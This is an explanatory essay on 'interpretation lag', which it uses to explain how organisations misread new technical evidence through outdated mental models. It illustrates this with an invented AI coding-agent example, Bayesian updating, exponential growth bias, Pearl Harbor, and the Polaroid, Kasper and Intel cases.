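# Interpretation lag: how organisations misread new technical evidence through outdated mental models

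## What interpretation lag is, and what it is not

Interpretation lag is the time between having evidence that a belief is out of date and reading that evidence correctly. It can arise wherever a technology changes faster than people's mental models of it, and it is easiest to see when two people look at the same figures.

In an invented example, a software company tests two versions of an AI coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on its own), released a year apart. The engineers sort the test tasks by how long a skilled programmer would take to do each one, then measure the share that each version completes.

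| Time a skilled programmer needs | Last year's version | This year's version |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 40% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2% | 31% |

An executive and an engineer get this table on the same day. The executive concludes that the tool has improved on small jobs but still fails more than two times in three on a half-day job. She renews the licences and changes nothing else. The engineer focuses on the bottom row because he knows that the company's automatic checks catch nearly all bad output and that another attempt costs a few dollars. If attempts are independent and each has a 31% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%. A year earlier, it was about 6%. He thinks the company should hand whole half-day jobs to the agent and rethink next year's hiring.

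Both have read the numbers correctly. She assumes a programmer must check every answer the tool gives, so each failure takes up a programmer's time, while he assumes he can leave it running and rerun it cheaply. Her assumption fitted last year's version well enough.

### The definitions

A mental model is one person's working picture of how something behaves, used to decide what new facts mean. A frame is a mental model that a group shares, such as a management team's idea of how its business makes money. At Polaroid, the camera maker, managers saw selling film as the way the business made money. An executive with an old mental model may have a colleague who corrects her, but if her whole team shares that model, everyone she might ask has the same picture.

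In the invented case, the tests ran in January, the table reached the executive in March, she accepted the engineer's reading in November, and the hiring plan changed the following February. The first two months are information lag, the time before evidence reaches the person who must judge it. The eight months from March to November are interpretation lag. The last three are action lag, the time between understanding the evidence and acting on it.

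The economist Thomas Schelling described several sources of action lag in a foreword reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). They include procrastination, decisions prolonged by internal disagreement, and people's inability to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion. The last could be action lag or interpretation lag, because a manager who waits to be sure may understand the evidence but want more, or may not understand how much it already settles.

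Interpretation lag also differs from conflict of interest, in which the executive understands the table in March but prefers not to act, perhaps because her own department would shrink. The two look the same from outside, since in both cases eight months pass and nothing changes. To tell them apart, we need some record of what she believed at the time. If she wrote to a friend in April that the agent would soon do half her department's work, that would show she had no interpretation lag.

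The definition includes the word "correctly", but usually only later events show which interpretation was correct, so anyone who measures the lag relies on knowledge that the people involved lacked. The definition also doesn't imply that the technical staff are right. The engineer could be the one with the outdated model, for instance if he still believed that customers would accept code no person had reviewed, despite repeated complaints about it.

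"Interpretation lag" is a descriptive label, not an established research term, and most of the relevant work goes by other names. Managerial cognition is the study of how managers' stored knowledge shapes what they notice and decide. James Walsh's 1995 review of that field, *Managerial and Organizational Cognition*, starts from the trade-off that the knowledge structures people build to process information can also limit their understanding of their surroundings. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and act on. Cognitive inertia is the tendency of a way of thinking to resist change. Psychologists distinguish it from belief perseverance because what persists is a habit of interpreting information rather than a particular belief. For example, an executive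 may accept every new figure but keep fitting each one into her old picture.

### Scanning, interpretation, learning

Daft and Weick (1984), in *Toward a Model of Organizations as Interpretation Systems*, argue that a firm can interpret information even though only people perceive and process it. In their account, managers share startling observations and discuss puzzling developments until they roughly agree on what these mean, and the firm keeps its mental maps and norms when individuals leave.

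Daft and Weick also assume that a relatively small group at the top does the interpreting for an organisation. Many employees collect data, and the top managers decide what the data mean for the organisation as a whole. If so, one outdated frame in that small group is enough to delay the entire firm, however well the engineers understand the technology. Daft and Weick support this working assumption with an observation from 1967 that people below vice president do not know about issues concerning the whole organisation. That may not hold in a company where researchers decide a lot among themselves.

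The process has three stages in their account:

1. Scanning is monitoring the environment and supplying managers with data about it.
2. Interpretation is translating events into shared understanding among upper management.
3. Learning is a new response or action based on that interpretation.

The action then produces new data, which feed back into the earlier stages. Information lag belongs to scanning, interpretation lag to the second stage, and action lag to the third. Conflict of interest has no stage of its own, though Daft and Weick concede that politics and goals complicate the cycle.

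Interpretation lag can sustain itself through the feedback loop. The executive who only renewed the licences never sees the agent attempt a half-day job inside her own company, so her inaction produces no data that could contradict her old model.

Daft and Weick sort organisations by whether managers believe the environment can be analysed and by how actively the organisation probes it. Combining these two properties gives four modes of interpretation.

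| | Passive organisation | Active organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers believe the environment can be analysed | Conditioned viewing: routine reports, read within traditional limits | Discovering: surveys, special studies, formal search |
| Managers believe it cannot | Undirected viewing: hunches, rumours, chance contacts | Enacting: experiments, trying things to see what happens |

Conditioned viewing looks like the mode most prone to interpretation lag. Managers in this mode rely on reports that developed over the years because somebody once thought those data important. At an English clothing company, for example, top managers routinely recorded economic conditions, past sales and weather forecasts, and used them to predict sales and schedule production. At another company in a similar line of business, managers talked to a few store buyers and salesmen and walked around shops to see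 what was selling. If customers' tastes had shifted for a reason unrelated to the economy or the weather, the first company would have had plenty of data but no record of the change itself. Sund's (2015) reworking of the model separates regular general scanning from irregular scanning on a specific issue, and the first company seems to have done only the regular kind.

Daft and Weick hypothesise that new organisations test their surroundings because they have little history to rely on, and that organisations search less as they age and feel less threatened. If so, a long run of success would plausibly be a risk factor for interpretation lag.

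Daft and Weick offer the whole model as a set of tentative hypotheses, and say they gave up accuracy in the details to keep it general and simple. *A Preliminary Empirical Test of Daft and Weick's Typology of Organizations*, an early test in a controlled setting, found only limited support for the predicted links between managers' view of the environment and the way they scan, interpret and decide. It did find a strong relationship between assumptions about the environment and the organisation's performance. The model's three stages are still useful as vocabulary, but its four modes deserve less trust.

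The 1984 paper contains one more idea, which limits where interpretation lag applies. Daft and Weick compare organisations to players of twenty questions, then describe a variant by the physicist John Wheeler in which the other players secretly choose no word. Each answers yes or no as he likes, provided that some word still fits all the answers so far, and the "solution" is created by the questioning. Some business questions also have no fixed answer yet. The executive's opinion does not affect whether the coding agent can finish a four-hour job, but her decisions and those of her competitors partly determine whether a market exists for software built that way. Until those decisions are made, nobody can be late in reading the market correctly.

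### Signal and noise at Pearl Harbor

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), the best-known study of missed warnings, examines why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack on its naval base in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. American code breakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages since 1940, in a secret programme called MAGIC. Wohlstetter borrowed two terms from communications engineering, using "signal" for a sign that points to the danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or contradictory signs around it. She concluded that officials had the relevant materials but missed them among "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

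The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, sets out her reasons. Signs from the Pacific competed for attention in Washington with a vast number from the war in Europe. There had been three alerts earlier in 1941, in June, July and October, and a history of false alarms. Only a few key people saw the MAGIC messages, and only briefly, and each assumed the others would interpret them the same way.

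That last detail matters for interpretation lag because when everyone assumes a common reading, nobody checks for a difference. The executive and the engineer could go eight months without finding out that they disagree, because if asked, they would describe the table in the same words.

Noise and an outdated model are separate problems, but people often cite Wohlstetter as if they were one. Noise makes a signal hard to pick out, while a model determines what people take the signal to mean once they have noticed it. Wohlstetter recognised both, and remarks that people tend to notice signs that support their current expectations. A. R. Northridge, in the CIA article *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, puts more weight on the model, arguing that a faulty stereotype of the Japanese led American officials to misjudge Japan's capabilities and intentions. Before the war, planners assumed that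 Japan lacked the strength for more than one invasion at a time. Because of that outdated assumption, the accurate observation that ships were moving toward Malaya made Hawaii look safer.

A good part of the failure at Pearl Harbor came from missing information rather than misreading. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* (2025) points out that Japan's army and navy used different codes from its diplomats, that the navy changed its codes several times in the months before the attack, and that the attacking fleet kept radio silence. Days before the attack, naval analysts in Hawaii told Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, that they did not know where four Japanese aircraft carriers were. Better analysis of diplomatic cables would not have located them. The museum's historian still considers the failure to imagine such an attack the greater blunder,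 and cites a January 1941 warning of a planned surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The American ambassador in Tokyo passed on the warning after hearing it second hand from the Peruvian minister, but Washington had no good means in Japan of checking it.

Six months after Pearl Harbor, the Americans anticipated the Japanese move on Midway and won the battle. They had better information by then, because they could read part of the main Japanese naval code, but the attack had also destroyed their old picture of Japan. Since both had changed, we can't tell from Midway whether a lack of information alone explains the failure to foresee Pearl Harbor.

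Wohlstetter's warning about hindsight is the part of her book that has lasted best. In a passage included in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), she observes that signs which later readers call unequivocal were ambiguous in December 1941, when plenty of evidence supported the wrong interpretations. Even news of the attack, which reached Manila some nine hours before Japanese aircraft did, did not strike officers there as a clear sign that they were next. Kirkpatrick thought in the 1960s that better-organised intelligence had largely cured the weaknesses she described, but the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 still cited her.

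### Four questions for any case

It is easy to say after the event that leaders "didn't get it". Four questions help test that claim. A case is interpretation lag, and the lag mattered, only if the answer to all four is yes.

1. **Did the leaders have the evidence?** That somebody in the building had it is not enough. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) reminds leaders that they must rely on staff for technical detail in fields where they will never be experts. An executive who received one line reading "performance up across all task lengths" did not have the table. For Pearl Harbor the answer is partly no, since no single person or agency held all the signals at any one time.

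2. **Did they read it differently from their staff?** This needs a record of both readings from the time, because people's memories of what they thought drift toward what turned out to be true. If leaders and staff shared the same wrong reading, the whole organisation may have been late, but then it is no use explaining the delay by the distance between the boardroom and the laboratory.

3. **Was their reading unreasonable at the time?** The engineer's 67% rests on independent attempts. If the agent fails the same tasks for the same reasons every time, reruns add nothing and the figure stays at 31%, so a sceptical executive would have had a point. Real disputes look like this too. *Against credulous AI hype*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes issue with the commentator Rob Wiblin over security tests of Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Wiblin found the results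 alarming. *Against credulous AI hype* stresses that Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time once Anthropic had removed two particular bugs from the test, while accepting that the model improved on earlier ones. A disagreement of that sort does not by itself show that either reader has an outdated model. Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs on new evidence, allows careful people who start from different assumptions to end up apart.

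4. **Would a correct reading have changed the decision?** Blum and Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat Pearl Harbor as a choice that an analyst faces between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. The choice depends on the probabilities and also on what each outcome would cost, so someone who reads the signs perfectly may still be right to wait. In the invented case the costs might settle the matter before anyone opens the table. If the company's contracts forbid code that no person has written, the executive's eight months cost it nothing.

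## How one person updates an outdated belief

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. We can use it to distinguish a person who misreads evidence from one who reads it well but started with a different belief.

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

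new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The engineer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the coding agent can do half-day jobs unsupervised, and the executive starts with odds of 1 to 19. The company gives the agent a trial that it would pass 60% of the time if it could do such jobs and 20% of the time if it could not. A pass is three times as probable if the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The agent passes three such trials. The results are independent, so their ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The engineer's odds are now 27 to 1, and the executive's are 27 to 19.

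| | Before | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Executive | 5% | 14% | 32% | 59% |

Both applied the rule perfectly. Their disagreement widened from 45 to 61 percentage points after the first pass, and a colleague could easily conclude that she was refusing to change her mind.

She also stays a fixed number of results behind him. It takes about 2.7 passes to raise odds of 1 to 19 to even, so she will reach his present confidence 2.7 passes from now. With one trial a quarter, that is eight months, which is how long she took to accept his reading in the invented case. A delay of that length therefore doesn't show that she misread anything. Her 5% may still be out of date, for instance if she formed it by watching last year's version, but then the error is in her prior and not in how she handles new results.

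This assumes that the trials, including the engineer's reruns, are independent. If all three used the same tasks, she would be right to stop updating at about 14%.

### Giving each result too little weight

Suppose the executive gives each pass too little weight. One simple model of this raises the likelihood ratio to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, a ratio of 3 becomes 1.73, so three passes multiply her odds by 5.2 instead of 27, and she ends at about 21% instead of 59%. Each pass still moves her belief in the right direction, but she needs six passes, rather than three, to reach 59%. Whether 21% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

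Psychologists call this pattern conservatism, and studied it with bags of poker chips. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 60% red chips and 40% blue, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag, draws chips from it one at a time, and asks the participant after each draw how likely it is that the bag is the mostly red one. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. Participants moved towards the right bag, but more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. In the classic account, *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Ward Edwards described the changes of opinion as very orderly and usually proportional to those prescribed by the rule, which is roughly what a constant power would produce.

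Researchers have never settled why this happens. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010) review the proposed explanations in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*. Edwards thought people might misjudge how strong the evidence from each chip was, or might judge single chips well but combine them badly. He also allowed that an artificial task full of numbers might confuse them. Other psychologists suggested that people cling to their first estimate.

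Corner and colleagues also suggest that participants may not trust the experimenter. In the classic experiments the draws were often not random, because the experimenter could feel for a chip of the colour he wanted. Anyone who suspected this had good reason to revise their beliefs less, since Bayes' rule gives less weight to a report from an unreliable source.

In the coding agent example, suppose likewise that the executive suspects whoever runs the trials of reporting one failure in four as a pass. If the claim is true, the chance of a reported pass is now 70%, made up of the 60% that really pass and a quarter of the 40% that fail. If the claim is false, the chance is 40%. The ratio between the two falls from 3 to 1.75, so three reported passes raise her confidence in the claim from 5% to 22%, almost exactly where underweighting the evidence left her. An observer can't tell from her final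 figure alone whether she is updating badly or has a sound reason for distrust. The observer would have to ask what she thinks of the people who ran the trials.

Later work has also narrowed the finding. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) point out that a survey of the field lists more than 500 standard experimental conditions, none of which used evidence weaker than a single chip from a 60:40 bag. They showed signals of 16 strengths to 500 people, who all started from a prior of 50%. People moved too little when a signal should have taken them to 67% or higher and too far when it should have taken them to below 60%, with the crossover at 64%. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were.

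A result with a ratio of 3 should take a person from 50% to 75%, which is in the range where people underreact, though not by much. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, people would treat it as about 2.6. Three such passes would bring the executive to 47%, much closer to the correct 59% than to 21%. People discount stronger evidence more, and would treat a ratio of 20 as about 7.6. The curve describes people who began at 50% and saw one signal, so it may overstate how far a sceptic who sees three would update. In a further test, participants gave too little weight to the number of signals.

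If people in offices behave like this, an executive will overreact to each anecdote about the agent and underreact to the one thorough trial. She may also buy too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence, as participants did when Augenblick and colleagues let them buy signals.

High stakes don't seem to remove the problem. Augenblick and colleagues looked at more than 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. In both markets, prices moved too much long before the outcome, when news is a weak guide to it, and too little near the end. The researchers had to infer the strength of the news from the time remaining, so this evidence is less direct than the experiment's. In the laboratory, people's errors in both directions did shrink as they gained experience.

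### Explaining a result away

Suppose instead that the executive believes vendors train their agents on the trial tasks, so that any agent would pass. A pass is then equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so she still gives the claim a 5% probability after three passes, or after thirty. Having a complete explanation for the evidence prevents her from updating at all, whereas underweighting it would only delay the update.

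She may be right about the vendors, in which case 5% is the correct answer. But if her explanation was true of last year's trials but not this year's, no number of further passes will correct her. She would need a different kind of evidence, such as a trial on tasks the company wrote last week.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment on this kind of resistance, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result, then read about the method and critics' objections to it. The students rated both studies and reported how far their views had shifted, on scales from −8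 to 8.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept welcome evidence at face value and look for flaws in unwelcome evidence. The same mixed evidence apparently moved the two groups further apart, as supporters said by the end that they had shifted 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had shifted 1.7 points further against it.

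After seeing only the bare result, both groups reported moving towards it, whichever way it pointed. They reported moving apart only after they had read the methods and the criticisms, so the detail may have helped them explain the result away.

The finding of biased ratings has held up well, but the claim about polarisation has not. In the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock describe an exact replication with 118 people recruited online. The ratings were close to the originals and the reported shifts were two to three times as large, but the early movement towards the bare result largely vanished. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found biased ratings in four studies, along with polarisation in people's reports of their own views on capital punishment.

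Those reports are weak evidence because people who say how much their views have changed may be describing how strongly they feel. According to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication that compared people's stated views before and after reading has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao, who ran one of the replications, concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that polarisation is real but infrequent. The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read both studies.

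Guess and Coppock (2018) fixed this in three experiments by randomly varying which evidence people saw. The experiments covered gun control (2,122 Americans, surveyed soon after a mass shooting in Orlando), the minimum wage (1,169 people) and, again, the death penalty (686 people). Of the 24 effects they estimated for supporters, opponents and moderates, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. In the death penalty experiment, people who saw two reports that it deters crime rated their belief in deterrence about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw two reports against deterrence, and the difference was about the same for supporters and opponents. On gun control, most views barely moved. Guess and Coppock can't rule out that some individuals moved against the evidence. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects several participant counts and estimates in the published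 paper but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

People often rate unwelcome evidence harshly but still shift their beliefs towards it, and the harsh rating may not be a mistake. Suppose the executive and the engineer both think that one trial in five is faulty, and that a faulty trial passes any agent. When the agent passes, both should become more suspicious of the trial, because a faulty trial is more likely to produce a pass than a sound one. The engineer, who began with 50% confidence in the agent, should now think there is a 38% chance that the trial was faulty. The executive, who began with 5%, should put that chance at 53%. Spending a meeting criticising the trial doesn't by itself show that she is ignoring it.

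### Falling behind a steady trend

The examples so far involved claims whose truth did not change. If a belief is about a quantity that keeps rising, a person can update in the right direction every time and still always underestimate it.

The adjustment rate, k, is the share of the gap between belief and observation that a person closes at each update. Suppose the longest job the agent can reliably finish grows by one hour each quarter, and the executive checks once a quarter with k = 0.25. If her estimate is three hours too low just after one check, it will be four hours too low by the next, because the true figure has risen by an hour. She then closes a quarter of that gap, which is one hour, and is three hours too low again. The agent takes three quarters to improve by three hours, so her estimate stays nine months out of date.

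The general result takes two lines. Let L be her lag just after an update, measured in the time between looks. By the next look it has grown to L + 1, and the update leaves (1 − k) of that. The lag holds steady when

L = (1 − k)(L + 1), which gives L = (1 − k)/k.

With k = 0.25, the lag is 0.75/0.25, or three periods, but it takes a while to build up. If the executive's picture is exactly right when the growth begins, she is about six months behind after a year and eight months behind after two.

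Some quantities double at regular intervals instead of growing by a fixed amount. The logarithm of such a quantity rises steadily, so the same formula holds for someone who thinks in multiples and closes a share k of the gap in the logarithm. Faster doubling makes the error larger but doesn't change the lag in months.

| Share of the gap closed (k) | Lag with quarterly looks | Times too low if the quantity doubles every 7 months | Times too low if it doubles every 4 months |
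|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 months | 14 | 108 |
| 0.25 | 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |

If the technology sped up from the slower pace to the faster one, the estimate of an executive with k = 0.25 would go from 2.4 times too low to 4.8 times too low, even though her habits hadn't changed. The 0.25 is only an illustration, but forecasters' actual revisions allow a rough estimate of k.

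The figures of 2.4 and 4.8 apply only to people who think in multiples, as on a logarithmic scale, and plenty of people probably don't. If she closes a quarter of the gap in plain hours instead, she ends up only 1.8 times too low at the slower pace and 2.2 times too low at the faster one, because the latest observation is so much larger than the earlier ones.

A low k is often sensible. If a shop's weekly sales vary around a stable average, its manager does well to move her estimate only a little each week, because most of each surprise is noise. But if the average starts to climb, her estimate will lag behind it. One way to reduce such a lag is to look more often. Someone who closes a quarter of the gap at each look can cut the lag from nine months to three by looking monthly instead of quarterly. Another way is to add the expected growth to the estimate before each look and correct only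 for the surprise. This removes the steady lag, but it requires knowing how fast the quantity is growing, and people are bad at judging compound growth.

### Misjudging exponential growth

If the longest job an agent can manage is now four hours and doubles every seven months, it was about 1.2 hours a year ago. Someone who expects it to grow by the same number of hours each year will predict a little under seven hours a year from now and under ten hours in two years. Continued doubling gives 13 hours in one year and 43 in two.

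Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". The early evidence comes from a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria, who showed people the first years of a series that grew about 2.7-fold each year and asked for the tenth. The correct answer was about 22,000, and nine participants in ten gave less than half of it. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* restates the result as a formula in which the true series grows as e to the power bx, but people typically continue it as though b were less than a fifth of its real value. For something that doubles every seven months, that would mean expecting each doubling to take about three years or longer. As the title says, seeing more of the series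 does not improve people's estimates.

Stango and Zinman measured this bias from survey questions about what a $1,000 purchase would cost to repay in monthly instalments and what interest rate that implied. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers accounted for many other differences between households. This is a correlation, and people who dislike financial arithmetic might differ in ways the study did not account for.

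In the early months of COVID-19, researchers could test how people understood exponential growth using real figures that the public was following. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants misunderstood how cases were growing. A short note telling them that cases in the United States were doubling every three days partly corrected this. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted case numbers from charts. They underestimated the numbers most when the chart had a linear scale and came closer when it had a logarithmic one.

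Other changes in presentation also help. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, an experiment with 227 Swiss university students in March 2020, participants given a doubling time showed less bias than those given a growth rate. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found a smaller error when the numbers fell instead of rising, though even then only about a quarter of participants given numbers did as well as the statistical norm. A company could use this by charting the cost of each finished job, which falls as the agent improves.

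*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that knowing about exponential growth bias didn't prevent it. People also don't notice the bias in themselves. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated their accuracy, even though they were paid for good answers. The paper distinguishes arithmetic errors from a misunderstanding of how growth compounds, and a calculator would fix only the first.

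Most of these experiments had a right answer because the experimenters had chosen the growth rule, but no one chooses the rule for a technology. An executive who predicts seven hours because she expects progress to slow may have good grounds and may turn out to be right. She shows exponential growth bias only if she accepts that the doubling will continue and still predicts seven.

### Whether expertise makes it worse

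In *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility* (2010), the management scholar Erik Dane argued that expertise can make people slower to update their beliefs. He used the term cognitive entrenchment for cases where an expert's mental models of a field are highly stable. Stable models make an expert quick on familiar problems but can make her slow to adapt when the rules change. Dane thought that experts could avoid this if their field kept changing, or if they gave some attention to things outside it. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own.

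Under Bayes' rule, a person could keep an outdated belief even while weighing every result correctly. If a veteran starts at even odds that AI coding tools are good, then watches them fail the half-day trial ten times over several years, her odds fall to 1 to 1,024. This is because a good agent fails that trial 40% of the time and a weaker one 80% of the time, so each failure halves the odds. When the new version passes three times, each pass triples her odds, bringing them to 27 to 1,024, or a probability of about 3%. A newcomer who also started at even odds but saw only the three passes would be at 96%.

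The veteran's arithmetic is right, but she has counted trials of old versions as trials of the new one. If the new version is different enough, those ten failures are weak evidence about it, and her estimate should be much closer to the newcomer's. If the versions share a basic weakness, the failures are still relevant and the newcomer is overconfident. Her experience may well make her the better judge of which is the case.

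There is little direct evidence on entrenchment. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the research, notes that the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. That makes training a weak defence, but it doesn't show that training does harm. The participants who improved with practice in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment were learning a task whose rules never changed, and Dane would also expect experience to help with such a task. A proper test would give veterans and newcomers the same new results just after the technology had changed, and measure how much each group changed its beliefs.

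## How a firm's shared assumptions decide what evidence means

A management team that shares an outdated frame has usually built the company around it. The monthly report tracks the old measures of success, and managers earn bonuses for hitting the old targets.

Raffaelli, Glynn and Tushman (2017), in *Flexing the Frame*, describe a top team's framing as a way of limiting what the team pays attention to. Managers make an innovation easier to judge by asking how well it fits the firm's existing strategy. This test works as long as the strategy does. Polaroid, Intel and Kodak each faced a change that undercut their main product. Some people in each company understood the change early, but the companies' leaders drew very different conclusions from what they knew.

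### Polaroid and the camera that sold no film

Sales at Polaroid, which made instant cameras, grew 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Polaroid*, Davies's lecture slides for an MIT course. Its managers drew two lessons from this growth. The first was that long, expensive research leads to great products, which create their own market. Polaroid had spent eight and a half years and $500 million on the SX-70 camera, which it launched in 1972. The second was that the profit is in the film. Polaroid sold cameras at or below cost and made its money on the high-margin film people kept buying for them, as razor companies do on blades.

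Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied Polaroid to see how managers' understanding of the world steers what a company learns to do. Polaroid's belief in research helped its digital work. According to Davies, the company set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research budget on digital imaging.

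The firm's belief in film worked against it. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti describes how the digital group tried in the mid-1980s to build a digital version of the classic instant camera, which would print pictures on the spot. The technology wasn't ready, so the group turned to a plain digital camera. By 1993 it had a working consumer prototype with about a million pixels, arguably the first of its kind.

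A camera that prints uses paper for every picture, but a plain digital camera uses no supplies that Polaroid could sell. This bothered senior managers a great deal, but not the digital group, because its members thought plain digital cameras were the future of photography. Davies' slides include a quotation from the company: "in the photographic business, all the money is in the software", where "software" means film.

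The senior managers won, and the group had to turn to a digital X-ray product, which failed. This was probably Helios, a medical imaging system that may have looked more like Polaroid's familiar business because it was a laser printer. Polaroid eventually agreed to sell the manufacturing and marketing rights, as Diagnostic Imaging's *Sterling to buy assets of Helios dry-laser program* reported. The company didn't launch a digital camera until 1996, three years after the prototype, priced at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. By 1997 it had lost $120 million to $130 million on digital imaging and still got more than 90% of its revenue from established products. It declared bankruptcy in 2001.

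The two sides at Polaroid seem to have agreed that the prototype worked, but they disagreed about whether a company could survive by selling it. The evidence does not fully support Gavetti's conclusion that Polaroid failed because its management refused to adapt its beliefs to the new reality. Some time before the bankruptcy, Polaroid had become the second-largest seller of digital cameras after Sony, according to InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*. It still saw printing as the better business, because competition in cameras was fierce and margins were low. That view may have reflected the managers' old assumptions, or it may have been an accurate description of the camera market. The managers badly misjudged how long people would keep buying film, but they may have been right that there was little money in the hardware. If so, an earlier launch would not have saved them.

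The belief in research also did some harm. A company that believes great products create their own market has little reason to ask customers what they want, and Davies notes that Polaroid saw little value in conventional market research. So its managers had few customer figures that could have contradicted their views.

### Information filters

*Architectural Innovation* (1990), by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, gives the standard account of how a firm's shared assumptions shape its reading of new evidence. It distinguishes a firm's knowledge of a product's parts from its knowledge of how those parts fit together, which it calls architectural knowledge. An architectural innovation changes how the parts fit together but keeps the basic idea behind each one. For example, a small portable fan has blades and a motor, as a large ceiling fan does, but they need to work together differently.

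While a design is new, engineers argue about everything. Once it settles, they divide into teams, often one for each major part. Each team learns which other teams it needs to talk to, which facts about their work matter, and which fixes usually succeed. Henderson and Clark called the habits of judging which facts matter "information filters". Engineers save a lot of time by ignoring whatever has never mattered before, and after some years they no longer notice they are doing it.

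When the architecture changes, every part still looks familiar, so nobody sees a reason to question the habits, and the engineers go on ignoring facts that have become important. Henderson and Clark, quoted by Raffaelli and colleagues, warn that part of such a firm's knowledge stops being useful and can even hold the firm back.

Henderson and Clark studied makers of aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In early aligners the patterned mask touched the wafer. Later ones held it a tiny distance away, and keeping that gap exact depended on how all the machine's parts worked together. Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of the early type, built the later type as a modified version of its old machine. When customers complained of inaccuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, which had been the usual cause of trouble with the old machines. After Canon brought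 out a much better aligner, Kasper's engineers examined it and judged it a copy of their own.

Kasper's engineers had the complaints and the rival machine in front of them, so this is a clear case of interpretation lag. A filter can also cause information lag, because people don't collect figures they consider irrelevant. At Polaroid, for example, managers lacked market research because of what they believed.

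### Intel and the rule that moved the factories

Intel started in 1968 as a maker of memory chips, and for a few years it had practically the whole market. It saw itself as "the DRAM company", after the type of memory chip it had been the first to sell successfully (Burgelman, 1991, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*). In the early 1980s Japanese manufacturers began to beat it. The fullest inside account is *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) by Andy Grove, Intel's president at the time. Commoncog's *Intel’s Near Death Moment* quotes it at length.

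According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996), Intel's early warnings began with managers who came back from Japan and said they had felt mocked there. Then managers at Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, said that Japanese memory chips were consistently better than American ones. Grove admits that Intel's people first attacked the data. After checking, they found that the claims were roughly right and began working on quality.

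By then Intel's managers had accepted the evidence. They took it to mean that Intel must make better memories, and spent the next few years looking for special designs and protected niches that might earn a higher price. The evidence could equally have meant that Intel should stop making memories, but managers who thought of Intel as the memory company didn't easily see it that way.

Meanwhile Intel's factories were switching to microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, which its managers had long treated as a sideline. Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who analysed Intel's exit from memory in a 1994 paper, *Fading Memories*, explains how this happened in a podcast excerpt on Metacast. Intel's rule was to give scarce factory space to whichever product earned the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips.

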